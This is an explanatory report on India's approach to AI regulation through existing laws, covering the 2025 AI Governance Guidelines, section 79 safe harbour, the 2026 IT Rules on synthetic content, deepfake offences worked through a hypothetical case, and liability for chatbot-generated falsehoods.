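# India's AI Governance Guidelines: regulating AI through existing laws instead of a dedicated AI act

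## What the November 2025 Guidelines decided, and the laws they rely on

India has no act of Parliament specifically for artificial intelligence. The government set out its approach in the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* ("the Guidelines"), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, released on 5 November 2025. The drafting committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India therefore did not need a separate AI law at that stage, "given the current assessment of risks".

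The Guidelines' approach is to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the banking regulator deals with the bank. If someone fakes a video of a politician to cheat people out of money, the police can use existing laws against impersonation and forgery. Neither case involves licensing the model. MeitY's (2025) press release for the launch quoted its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, on "using existing legislation wherever possible". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts AI systems by risk and puts strict duties on the riskiest. *AI governance guidelines*, from the consultancy EY, draws the same contrast and notes that India imposed no new restrictions.

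The government did not hold this position for long. By October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, held that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). By 6 December, the consultation paper he had promised was overdue, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported.

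### The conditions attached to the decision

The committee claimed that existing laws cover many of AI's risks, but in the same chapter of the Guidelines it called for an urgent review of India's laws to find the gaps. Its example was the act against prenatal sex selection, which it wanted the government to review because AI models that read radiology images could be misused to reveal the sex of a foetus.

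Where a review found a gap, the committee preferred to amend the existing law. It wanted the Information Technology Act to clarify how its categories, written in 2000, apply to companies that build or run AI systems. It thought copyright law might need to change to allow large-scale training, and it raised the possibility of new individual rights, such as a right to move one's data between services. The action plan lists new statutes only at the end, for risks and capabilities that emerge later. The government's February summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), includes that item too.

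The action plan has three stages but sets no dates. In the short term, the government was to create an AI Governance Group, a small body of officials and regulators under the Principal Scientific Adviser, with a committee of experts to brief it. It was also to analyse legal gaps, settle who is liable for what along the chain from developer to user, and publish a master circular listing the regulations that already apply. In the medium term, it was to amend the laws and have a national database of AI incidents working. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up, would test systems and give technical advice, while sectoral regulators would keep the power to enforce.

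Beyond obeying the law, most of what the committee asked of companies is voluntary, such as codes of practice, audits, transparency reports and a channel for complaints. It suggested rewarding firms that adopt these measures with government certification, for example, or access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity). It expected regulators to make some of the measures mandatory as the industry matured. The committee favoured graded liability, with responsibility depending on the company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. It left open how a court or regulator should weigh these three factors against each other.

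The committee's "current assessment of risks" was provisional because it came before the data. The committee sorted AI's dangers into six categories, from malicious use to loss of control, but wrote that India still needed to collect empirical data on the harms AI causes there. It proposed the incident database for that purpose. The lack of data is presumably why the committee added "at this stage".

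The policy depends on existing regulators for nearly all of its force. The committee wrote that existing laws work only if regulators apply them predictably and on time. It also acknowledged that regulatory capacity is limited, that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies, and that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI systems they buy or to oversee their use.

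### Two years of drafting

Work on the text began in 2023, when the government formed a high-level advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, followed by a subcommittee on AI governance. Rautray's *AI Governance Guidelines* dates the subcommittee to 9 November 2023 and reports that it released an analysis of gaps in the existing legal framework on 6 January 2025. That analysis had already been released when the later committee asked for an urgent review of legal gaps.

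MeitY opened the January draft for public comment and received more than 2,500 submissions from companies, universities, think tanks, government bodies and individuals. In July 2025 it appointed a new committee to review them and finish the guidelines. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes the members as coming from government, academia and industry. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee. He and two other members, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, had sat on the earlier subcommittee that wrote the draft. The membership list also includes ministry officials and a partner at a law firm. It includes nobody from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the securities regulator or any other sectoral regulator, although the guidelines leave enforcement to these regulators.

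The Guidelines adapt their seven principles, or "sutras", from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

Of the seven principles, "innovation over restraint" is the closest to a rule for making decisions. Other things being equal, it puts responsible innovation ahead of caution. The committee likewise advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, and to concentrate on real and present harm or threats to life and livelihood.

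### Which documents bind anyone

Indian AI policy documents differ greatly in legal weight, but news reports tend to call them all "rules". The table lists five kinds, from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Information Technology Act, 2000 | Binding on everyone within its terms |
| Rules | The central government, under a power in an act | IT Rules, 2021, as amended in February 2026 | Binding, within the limits of that power |
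| Regulator's direction | A body with statutory powers | The 2022 directions of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, to report cyber incidents within six hours | Binding on those whom the body may direct |
| Advisory | A ministry | MeitY's March 2024 advisory on AI models | No independent force; the ministry's view of what the law requires |
| Guideline | A ministry or committee | The Guidelines of November 2025 | None |

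Government rules need an act that authorises them. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology began *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* by citing the sections of the IT Act that gave it the power to issue them. In February 2026, the government used its powers under the same act to extend the present IT Rules to AI-generated content. It notified the change on 10 February with effect from 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in India*, counts these amendments as India's first binding obligations specific to AI and says they apply only to intermediaries, roughly the companies that carry or host other people's material. They create no new duties for a bank or hospital that uses AI in its own decisions.

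Advisories are harder to classify. In a March 2024 advisory, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, with immediate effect. After sharp criticism, it withdrew the advisory and issued a milder one. Carnegie India (2024) attributes the episode to competing views within the government. The ministry still issues advisories. In December 2026 it asked platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

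MeitY has also tried to make its advisories binding. Draft rules of 30 March 2026, revised on 21 April, would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk losing their legal immunity, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). In August an official said the ministry might bring this requirement into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The requirement would probably not make the AI Guidelines themselves binding, because MeitY would have to state the legal basis of each instrument and the class of intermediaries it covers, and the Guidelines are a committee's recommendations to everybody. However, a later advisory that copied parts of them could bind platforms.

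### The laws on the committee's list

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is India's main law on computers, online offences and platforms. Section 66D makes it an offence to cheat people by impersonating someone through a computer, and section 79 sets out when a platform is liable for what its users post. The committee called the act the backbone of digital regulation but said it needed an update because it was more than two decades old. A proposed replacement, the Digital India Act, has been a draft since 2023, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

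Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. Under the act, a company generally needs a person's consent to process their data, must use the data only for the purpose it stated, and should collect no more than that purpose requires. A Data Protection Board investigates breaches. The committee relied on the act as an existing law, but it had not taken effect when the Guidelines came out because the government had yet to finalise its rules.

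The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, is the general criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code. The offences the committee picked out, none of them specific to AI, include cheating by personation, forgery for the purpose of cheating, the sale or circulation of obscene material, and defamation. Police and prosecutors enforce the code through the criminal courts, so a conviction requires proof against a particular accused.

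The Consumer Protection Act, 2019, covers unfair trade practices, misleading advertisements and deficient services. The committee thought it could apply when a seller exaggerates what an AI health device can do, or when an automated system sells people unsuitable financial products. The Central Consumer Protection Authority can order corrective advertising and impose penalties for misleading claims.

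The committee also cited the regulators of individual industries. The RBI oversees banks and other lenders, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) oversees the stock markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India oversees insurers. Their older requirements on cybersecurity and outsourcing extend to firms that use AI. For health, the committee cited the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines on AI, and for telecoms, a voluntary fairness standard. It listed all of these together as evidence of evolving oversight, but regulators cannot enforce a voluntary standard.

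### How safe harbour works

Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries conditional immunity, known as safe harbour, for other people's content. It comes up in almost every Indian dispute about harmful material online, such as when a well-known doctor wants to hold a video site responsible for a stranger's upload of a fake video in which the doctor recommends a useless pill.

The site must first be an intermediary. Indian Kanoon's *Section 2(1)(w) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on another person's behalf, or provides a service with respect to that record. The definition includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. It applies to "any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for its users' posts but not for its own material.

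Companies and the government can therefore argue about intermediary status case by case. In September 2026 the government questioned whether Meta counts as an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). For chatbots and other generative AI, ministers told Parliament in July that the answer depends on the nature and functions of the service, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The drafting committee had been a little more definite, as it thought the immunity would not cover many AI systems that generate or modify content.

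The site's exemption from liability also depends on its role. Under section 79, reproduced in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), the site meets this condition if it only provides access to a system over which others send or store information, or if it hosts the video without having started the transmission, chosen who receives it, or selected or altered its contents. A site that stored the doctor's video exactly as the stranger uploaded it has a good case, but a site that edited it does not.

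To qualify for the exemption, a site must observe due diligence as well as remain passive. Parliament wrote the exemption into the act in 2008 and left the government to define the required diligence, which it did in rules issued in 2011 and again in the IT Rules of 2021, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The duties have since become stricter. By August 2026, platforms had three hours to remove unlawful posts after a valid direction and two hours to remove sensitive content, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026).

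Even a diligent site loses the immunity if it conspired in the unlawful act, or aided or induced it. It also loses the immunity if it fails to quickly take down material on its system after it learns, or the government notifies it, that someone is using the material to commit an unlawful act.

Losing the protection of section 79 exposes a platform to whatever other laws apply, but it is not itself an offence. The Supreme Court described the section as "an exemption provision" in its *Shreya Singhal* judgment, in a passage quoted by a later ruling in the CYRILLA database. Government statements can make losing the exemption sound like a conviction. In August 2026 the government said that platforms which break the rules lose their protection and become liable to prosecution, as IANS's *Govt: Internet Must Stay Free of Obscene Content, Deepfakes* (2026) reported.

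The doctor would still have to show that some other law makes the site liable for the video, and a prosecutor would have to prove every element of a crime, including the company's knowledge or intent where the offence requires it. If no such law applies, the site is not liable for the video even without safe harbour. Safe harbour never protected the uploader, and it does not protect a lender whose own model rejects an applicant. In November 2026 the government was considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms drive, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026).

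### Annexure 4: seven harms and the statutes beside them

The committee's most concrete support for relying on existing law is Annexure 4 of the Guidelines, a one-page table that lists seven harms and the statutes that apply to each.

| Harm | Laws the committee named |
|---|---|
| An AI-generated sexually explicit video depicting a child | IT Act; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita; Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 |
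| Impersonation with a deepfake | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita; IT Act |
| Training a model on a person's data without consent | DPDP Act; IT Act |
| Misleading advertising about an AI service | Consumer Protection Act |
| Copyrighted material in AI-generated content without permission | Copyright Act, 1957 |
| AI-driven trading that artificially moves the securities market | SEBI Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949; SEBI and RBI guidelines |
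| Discrimination by AI hiring tools | Code on Wages, 2019; Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989; Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019; Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 |

The original gets the name of the child protection act wrong ("Prevention" for "Protection"). It also cites no sections, which is a bigger drawback. A victim who has only the name of a statute can see that Parliament has legislated on something close to her problem. She cannot tell whether the conduct fits the wording of an offence or a duty, or whether that duty falls on the developer, the company using the system, the platform or the individual user. She also cannot tell which body would act on her complaint or what it could order.

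Several rows look weaker when compared with the committee's own text. For deepfakes, the committee relied on section 66D of the IT Act, which covers cheating. Someone who fakes a video to humiliate a colleague may not have cheated anyone, in which case a prosecutor would need a different provision. For personal data, it named an act that had not taken effect, and it said it was unresolved how far that act's exemptions let developers train models on publicly available personal data. On copyright, it was still waiting for another government committee's recommendations on whether developers may train on protected works.

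The table's row on hiring lists the most statutes, but its coverage is perhaps the least certain. Three of the four acts name the group they protect in their titles: people with disabilities, transgender people, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The table does not show which law, if any, would help an applicant whom a recruitment tool rejects because of age or home address.

The committee labelled the table in Annexure 4 "illustrative" and acknowledged gaps elsewhere. The table is a useful starting point for finding relevant laws, but it is much weaker evidence that India could do without an AI law, partly because it leaves out some harms. The committee's six categories of risk include loss of control over AI systems and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the table has no row for either. For cyberattacks, the previous page does cite the CERT-In directions on reporting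 incidents. For loss of control, the committee named no statute and instead recommended human oversight, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers, which the guidelines do not make binding.

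## Deepfakes shared on social media platforms

The committee's table gives no section numbers for deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, so a hypothetical case helps identify the relevant sections. In this case, somebody uploads a video to a platform with tens of millions of Indian users. The video shows a schoolteacher, who is not famous, taking cash from a parent in return for exam marks. The meeting never happened, and the uploader generated the scene from photographs and a recording of a school assembly. The teacher wants the platform to remove the video and the police to find whoever made it.

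The older offences apply mainly to the person who made or posted the video, while the February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules applies to the platform.

### The offences a prosecutor could use

The first six offences in the table come from the IT Act and the last four from the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita.

| Section | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum penalty, first conviction | Does a wholly synthetic video fit? |
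|---|---|---|---|
| 66C | Fraudulent or dishonest use of another person's electronic signature, password or other unique identification feature | 3 years and ₹100,000 | Only if a face or voice is such a feature |
| 66D | Cheating by personation through a computer or communication device | 3 years and ₹100,000 | Yes, if it cheats somebody |
| 66E | Knowingly capturing, publishing or transmitting an image of a person's private area without consent, in circumstances that violate privacy | 3 years, ₹200,000, or both | Doubtful |
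| 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material electronically | 3 years and ₹500,000 | Yes |
| 67A | The same, for material containing a sexually explicit act | 5 years and ₹1 million | Yes |
| 67B | Publishing, creating or downloading sexual material that depicts a child | 5 years and ₹1 million | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| 319 | Cheating by pretending to be someone else | 5 years, a fine, or both | Yes, if it cheats somebody |
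| 336 | Making a false electronic record in order to injure, defraud or support a claim | 2 years, a fine, or both; 3 years and a fine if meant to harm reputation; 7 years and a fine if meant for cheating | Depends on whose record it pretends to be |
| 294 | Selling, distributing or publicly exhibiting obscene material | 2 years and ₹5,000 | Yes |
| 356 | Publishing an imputation, knowing or intending that it will harm a person's reputation | 2 years, a fine, both, or community service | Yes |

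The older law covers sexual deepfakes fairly well. Sections 67 and 67A apply to "material" regardless of how it was made, so a prosecutor need not show that a camera recorded anything. Section 67B expressly mentions creating digital images, and the child protection act covers computer-generated images that look like a real child. Section 294 may add little, because the Supreme Court held in *Sharat Babu Digumarti* (2016) that the IT Act displaces the general obscenity offence for electronic material.

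Section 66E protects the image of a person's own private area, so if the uploader had put the teacher's face on an invented naked body, the defence could argue that the body was not hers. A prosecutor would do better with section 67A if the video showed a sexual act, or with section 67 if it did not.

Existing law also clearly covers fraud. If the fake teacher had asked parents to pay school fees into a new account, and one of them had paid, prosecutors could use both section 66D and section 319.

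The bribery video is harder to prosecute because it is neither sexual nor a swindle. Cheating requires that the deceived person hand over property or do something that damages *that person*, but this video deceives its viewers and harms the teacher. If the school believes the video and dismisses her, a prosecutor would have to argue that the dismissal damaged the school itself.

Forgery looks more promising, since section 336 specifically penalises forgery meant to harm a reputation. But section 335 defines a false electronic record largely by authorship. The maker must intend people to believe that a particular person made or authorised the record, when that person did not. A fake clip that the teacher seems to have filmed herself might qualify, but a fake hidden-camera recording isn't presented as any particular person's work. The definition also covers somebody who alters an existing record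 without authority, which fits a face swapped into genuine footage, but a wholly synthetic video has no original to alter. The prosecutor must also prove dishonesty or fraud, and malice alone may not amount to either.

Section 66C has the same mental element, and it is unclear whether it covers faces. A court could call a face a "unique identification feature", since people unlock phones with their faces. But the section lists this phrase after signatures and passwords, so a defendant could argue that it covers only features used to log in or authenticate.

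That leaves defamation, which fits the video well because it is a visible representation that accuses a named person of taking bribes. But defamation is among the least convenient offences for a victim to pursue. Police officers of inspector rank and above can investigate IT Act offences, but they need a magistrate's order to investigate defamation, and the teacher would have to file the complaint herself against somebody whose name she may not know. Until 2015 the police might have tried section 66A of the IT Act, which covered offensive and false messages, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal* as too vague.

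None of the ten sections makes it an offence simply to fabricate a realistic video of someone without her consent.

### What the February 2026 rules require

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) address the platform's responsibility for the same video. Companies had ten days after notification to comply before the rules took effect.

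The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information". This means audio, images or video that someone has made or altered with a computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. Kumar (2026) points out in *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India* that the test depends on what viewers perceive, not on the technology.

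The ministry excluded from the definition ordinary editing that leaves the meaning intact, such as colour correction or noise reduction. It also excluded good-faith documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including illustrative ones, unless the result is a false document. The third exclusion covers tools that only improve accessibility, quality, translation or searchability without generating any material part of the content. This exempts subtitles but probably not a speech dubbed in a cloned voice, which contains newly generated audio.

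The teacher's video is clearly covered. What the platform must do with it depends on a division between banned and permitted synthetic content.

Services that people can use to create or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to keep out unlawful material. The ministry's examples include child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, obscene content, false documents, and material related to obtaining explosives or weapons. It also lists false depictions of a person's identity, voice, conduct or statements "in a manner that is likely to deceive", which describes the bribery video almost exactly. In the gazette, the ministry treats such depictions as violations of existing law, although the criminal statutes contain no general offence of deceptive depiction. It has therefore told platforms to block some videos whose makers a prosecutor might struggle to convict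 of anything but defamation. A court would have to decide whether the ministry could do this by rule, without Parliament.

Permitted synthetic content must carry a label. On images and video, the label must be easy to notice, and audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. Where technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) with a unique identifier for the service that made or altered it. The service may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

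Before publishing content, a "significant social media intermediary", which is a platform with more than five million registered users in India, must also ask uploaders to declare whether it is synthetic, check the answer with appropriate technical tools, and label the content if either the declaration or the check confirms that it is synthetic. Someone who uploads a deepfake to ruin a teacher will answer no, so labeling it depends on the platform's detection software. The rules require only "reasonable and proportionate" measures for this check, and Kumar expects disputes over what counts as reasonable.

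### How quickly the platform must remove the video

The amendment shortened every main deadline for removals and complaints.

| What starts the clock | Before | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer, about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| An individual's complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images of that person | 24 hours | 2 hours |
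| A complaint seeking removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The teacher's fastest route is to complain to the platform herself. The two-hour limit has received less attention than the three-hour one, but she can use it without a lawyer or a police officer. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, confirmed in Parliament that the two-hour limit covers impersonation as well as nudity. If the platform refuses, she can appeal to one of the central government's Grievance Appellate Committees.

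A court order or official notice is slower to obtain but gives better protection against reposted copies. Large platforms must now use automated tools to find exact copies of content they removed under the three-hour rule, whereas before they only had to "endeavour" to do so. As worded, this duty does not cover cropped or re-edited versions, or content that a platform removed solely because the victim complained.

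LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that the three-hour limit applies to unlawful posts of every kind, which headlines about "deepfake rules" tend to obscure. A government notice about a typed political post sets the same deadline as one about the teacher.

The amendment sets no fine for a platform that misses a deadline or omits a label. A large platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaches the rules is deemed to have failed in its due diligence, and usually loses safe harbour as a result. On these facts, the platform would then face a defamation claim, on the argument that it kept publishing the content after it knew about it.

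Services must also warn users that making banned content may lead to suspension and, where the law allows, disclosure of their identity to the victim. Disclosure would help the teacher a good deal. However, the clause requiring a service to act on violations refers to synthetic content that needs a label and omits the banned kinds, apparently through a drafting error. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, corrected a different error, the amendment's citation of the code of criminal procedure as a source of offences, but did not change this clause.

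### The October draft and the April proposal

MeitY had released a draft on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November, according to Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm. MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) would have required a label covering at least 10% of the visual display, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final rules replaced this fixed minimum with the word "prominently". Film-makers and advertisers therefore avoid a large block across the picture, but platforms have to guess how small a label can be.

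In other ways the final rules are stricter. The draft accepted either a label or an identifier, as long as people could see or hear it. The final version requires a label and, where feasible, metadata. The ministry also extended the labelling duty beyond services that help people create or alter synthetic content to include those that help people publish or share it, and added the list of banned content.

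The draft did not change the deadlines, so people who commented on it had no reason to discuss the three-hour limit, which became the most disputed part of the amendment.

In April 2026 the ministry proposed tightening the labelling rule again. The rule now requires a label with "prominent visibility in the visual display". The proposal would require a "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content. According to ThePrint, a disclosure in only the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The ministry added the change to the draft package that would make its advisories binding, and extended the comment period to 7 May.

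### Enforcement and litigation so far

The government has mostly reported the number of activities it has undertaken on deepfakes. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026) gives the government's July figures: 13 approved projects on responsible AI for deepfake detection, and 6,650 cyber security workshops that reached more than 1.13 million people. These figures don't measure how often platforms meet the two-hour deadline or how often the police find uploaders.

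Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, report from Meta's transparency data that the company restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025 and 41,400 in the second half of that year. The new deadlines took effect during this period and may have contributed to the rise. But the figures do not separate deepfakes from other posts, and the journalists also point to automated flagging after youth protests in May.

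The government's Press Information Bureau says most takedowns over the past two years targeted financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children, but the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after the protests was political. They could both be right, since they describe different periods. Information about the notices sent through Sahyog, the government's takedown portal, might settle the matter, but Surya and Usmani report that a freedom-of-information request about them went unanswered.

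It is unclear who sends the notices. In October, a senior official said that MeitY was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). Surya and Usmani report that around the start of December, film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy learned from a notification that X had restricted his satirical post after a blocking request from MeitY. They also describe an Instagram user who never learned who had requested the restriction in their case.

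In the best-known deepfake litigation of 2026, petitioners who wanted more regulation filed a public-interest petition asking the Gujarat High Court to act on the spread of AI-generated fakes. During the case, the court directed X to join the Sahyog portal, which X had unsuccessfully challenged in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025. X applied in August 2026 to have the direction modified, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported. The next month, the Supreme Court halted the Gujarat proceedings while it considered the central government's request to transfer the case to the Supreme Court, according to Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*. The stay does not decide whether the February amendment is valid.

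If someone does challenge the ban on deceptive depictions, an older ruling may matter more. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment to the same IT Rules. Under that amendment, platforms risked losing their safe harbour over posts about the government's business that an official unit had marked as fake, false or misleading. A challenger could argue that the ban is similarly broad. The ministry could answer that it covers realistic fabrications of people and events, a much narrower category than false statements in general, and that it gives no official the power to certify what is true.

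### The main criticisms

Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, argues that tight deadlines leave little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that also remove parody, satire and political commentary. The liability rules add to this free speech concern by favouring removal. A platform may lose its safe harbour if it leaves up an unlawful fake, but the amendment expressly lets it keep that protection if it removes lawful satire in compliance with the rules.

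Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. They are plainly right in the teacher's case, because most of the damage to her reputation could happen in the first evening. The ministry also points to safeguards on official notices. The officer who sends one needs written authorisation, and a police officer must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. Both checks are internal to the government, and neither gives the person who posted the content a hearing before the platform removes it.

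The reply is therefore much more persuasive for a victim's complaint than for a government notice. A victim who reports a video of herself as fake is usually in a position to know, while the sender of a government notice may be the target of the criticism. Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* describes officials using section 79 notices against posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little transparency. The ministry's December advisory would help a little, since it asks platforms to tell users what action they took and what violation the notice alleged. Hindustan Times notes that the advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which the government issues on grounds such as national security and public order.

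A more practical criticism of labels is that people can remove them. The rules forbid services from helping users strip a label, but they do not bind someone who crops the picture on his own laptop. Recording the screen also produces a new file without the old metadata. A video made at home with a freely downloadable model may never have had a label, because no intermediary took part in making it. The ministry's answer is a second check at upload, where large platforms must look for synthetic content whatever the uploader declares. This is sensible, but it works only as well as the detector. The April proposal would require a label on screen throughout the video, which would prevent people from removing it by trimming the first few seconds, but not by cropping the picture.

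Kumar thinks someone may challenge the labels as compelled speech, though courts might uphold them as a protection against deception. He also notes that traceable metadata raises privacy questions. He expects the deadlines to fall hardest on small platforms, because only large companies with automated systems can realistically meet them. The user declaration requirement applies only to large platforms, but the takedown deadlines apply to all intermediaries.

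Freshfields, an international law firm, notes that the new definition does not cover text. If the uploader had posted an invented written confession in the teacher's name instead of a video, nobody would have had to label it. Prasada included text among the synthetic threats when he described the rules to Parliament. The ministry's October draft covered "information" of any kind, which could have required a label on every plausible paragraph written by a chatbot. Dropping text made the rule workable. The teacher would still have some protection, because a forged confession is subject to the takedown deadlines and defamation law.

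The most serious gap concerns the person who made the video, because the February rules place their duties on intermediaries. A false declaration at upload may breach the platform's terms, but the amendment attaches no penalty to it. The rules' warnings of punishment for users refer to existing offences, which offer little basis for prosecuting someone over a humiliating video that is neither sexual nor fraudulent. One defence of this arrangement is that a platform is easy to identify and can act within hours, whereas an anonymous uploader may be abroad, and a new crime of making deepfakes could apply to comedians. Still, the teacher has a fairly strong right to have the video removed but little prospect of seeing its maker convicted.

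### What court orders on name and likeness add

Civil courts can act directly against the person who made a deepfake. India has no statute on personality rights, which are a person's rights to control the use of their name, face and voice. Judges have developed them from privacy, trade mark law and the tort of passing off (misrepresenting goods or services as someone else's). Verma and Luthra (2026), in *Regulation By Injunction*, observe that cases about AI reached the courts before Indian law on how to govern it was fully settled.

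In September 2023, the Delhi High Court temporarily barred named defendants and unknown persons from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and other attributes without permission, including through AI and deepfakes. It also directed action against offending links. The judge accepted that news, satire and genuine criticism of famous people remain lawful. In July 2024, the Bombay High Court went further in the singer Arijit Singh's case, holding that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission infringes the celebrity's rights.

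Such orders have advantages over a prosecution. The claimant does not have to prove a crime, and a judge can grant an interim order within days, before anyone has identified the uploader. A court can also order platforms to disclose what they know about an account. Serving the order on a platform starts the three-hour deadline and triggers its duty to look for exact copies.

Most of the well-known court orders protect celebrities, and part of the courts' reasoning depends on fame. An actor can show that his face sells products and that an unauthorised advertisement takes business from him. A schoolteacher, whose face has no such market value, would have to rely on privacy and defamation law, which do not require fame.

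A 2021 Delhi High Court case offers some precedent for helping a private person. Someone had copied a woman's ordinary social media photographs to a pornographic site. The court ordered the site to remove them, told search engines to stop listing them, and required steps against identical copies. The photographs were genuine and inoffensive, but their appearance on a pornographic site caused harm. A court willing to grant that order should have little difficulty granting one against a fabricated video.

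The remaining obstacle is access to the courts, because a High Court case requires lawyers and money. The teacher may have to return to court, or at least to the platforms, whenever a new version appears. An injunction binds the parties and accounts it describes, so the next victim has to bring her own case.

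## AI tools that produce unlawful content themselves

The platform in the teacher's case only hosted someone else's video. A company is in a different position if it also supplied the tool that made the video, or if its chatbot writes something unlawful that nobody asked for. Suppose a user types only the name and city of an accountant in Pune, and the chatbot falsely replies that she served two years in prison for fraud. The user didn't request or spread the false claim, so if safe harbour protects the chatbot's owner, the accountant may have nobody to sue.

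### The wording of the IT Act

A company can be an intermediary for one record and not for another, because it qualifies only if it handles the record "on behalf of another person" or provides "any service with respect to that record". Section 79 protects an intermediary only for "third party information, data, or communication link made available or hosted by him", and a host must not "select or modify the information contained in the transmission".

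Under this wording, the chatbot's owner is probably an intermediary for the user's question, which it receives and stores on the user's behalf. The answer is harder to classify. The owner can argue that it also provides a service with respect to the answer, and that the user started the exchange and received the reply. But although its own model produced the answer, the owner must also show that the answer is third-party information whose contents it did not select.

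Because of this difficulty, the Guidelines express doubt that safe harbour covers many generative systems and call for the IT Act to be amended. They do not specify what should happen to developers and deployers who neglect the act's due diligence duties.

Eight months later, an MP asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that lead users to other people's content from those that generate their own. Prasada replied that classification depends on the service. The government added only that it would put any measures it considered necessary through the usual legislative procedures, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*.

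### Three ways of supplying a model

The accountant's case involves a standalone chatbot, whose owner has a weak claim to immunity for text the model invents. The owner has a better claim if the chatbot searches the web and reproduces a newspaper's false sentence about the accountant with a link, because the owner then resembles a search engine, which the act expressly lists as an intermediary. The comparison no longer holds if the model misreads a true report about another woman with the same name, because the newspaper never accused the accountant.

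When a social network has a built-in image generator, the generated image and the post containing it are two separate records. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X. If a man uses Grok to digitally undress a colleague in a photograph and then posts the result himself, X hosts his post as it would any other. If Grok's own account publishes the image in reply to his request, X's corporate group has supplied both the image and the post. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, therefore distinguishes platforms that host an independent developer's AI tool from those that build in their own, and X cannot easily describe Grok as an independent developer's tool.

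The third arrangement splits the work between two companies. For example, a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, using a model it rents from a developer through an API. The agency writes the standing instructions, adds its own documents and puts its name on the chat window. If the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a hotel has bedbugs, each company can blame the other, but both would have trouble claiming protection under section 79. The agency was answering its own customers, so it was hardly acting "on behalf of another person". The developer can argue that it was acting for the agency, but its model composed the false statement.

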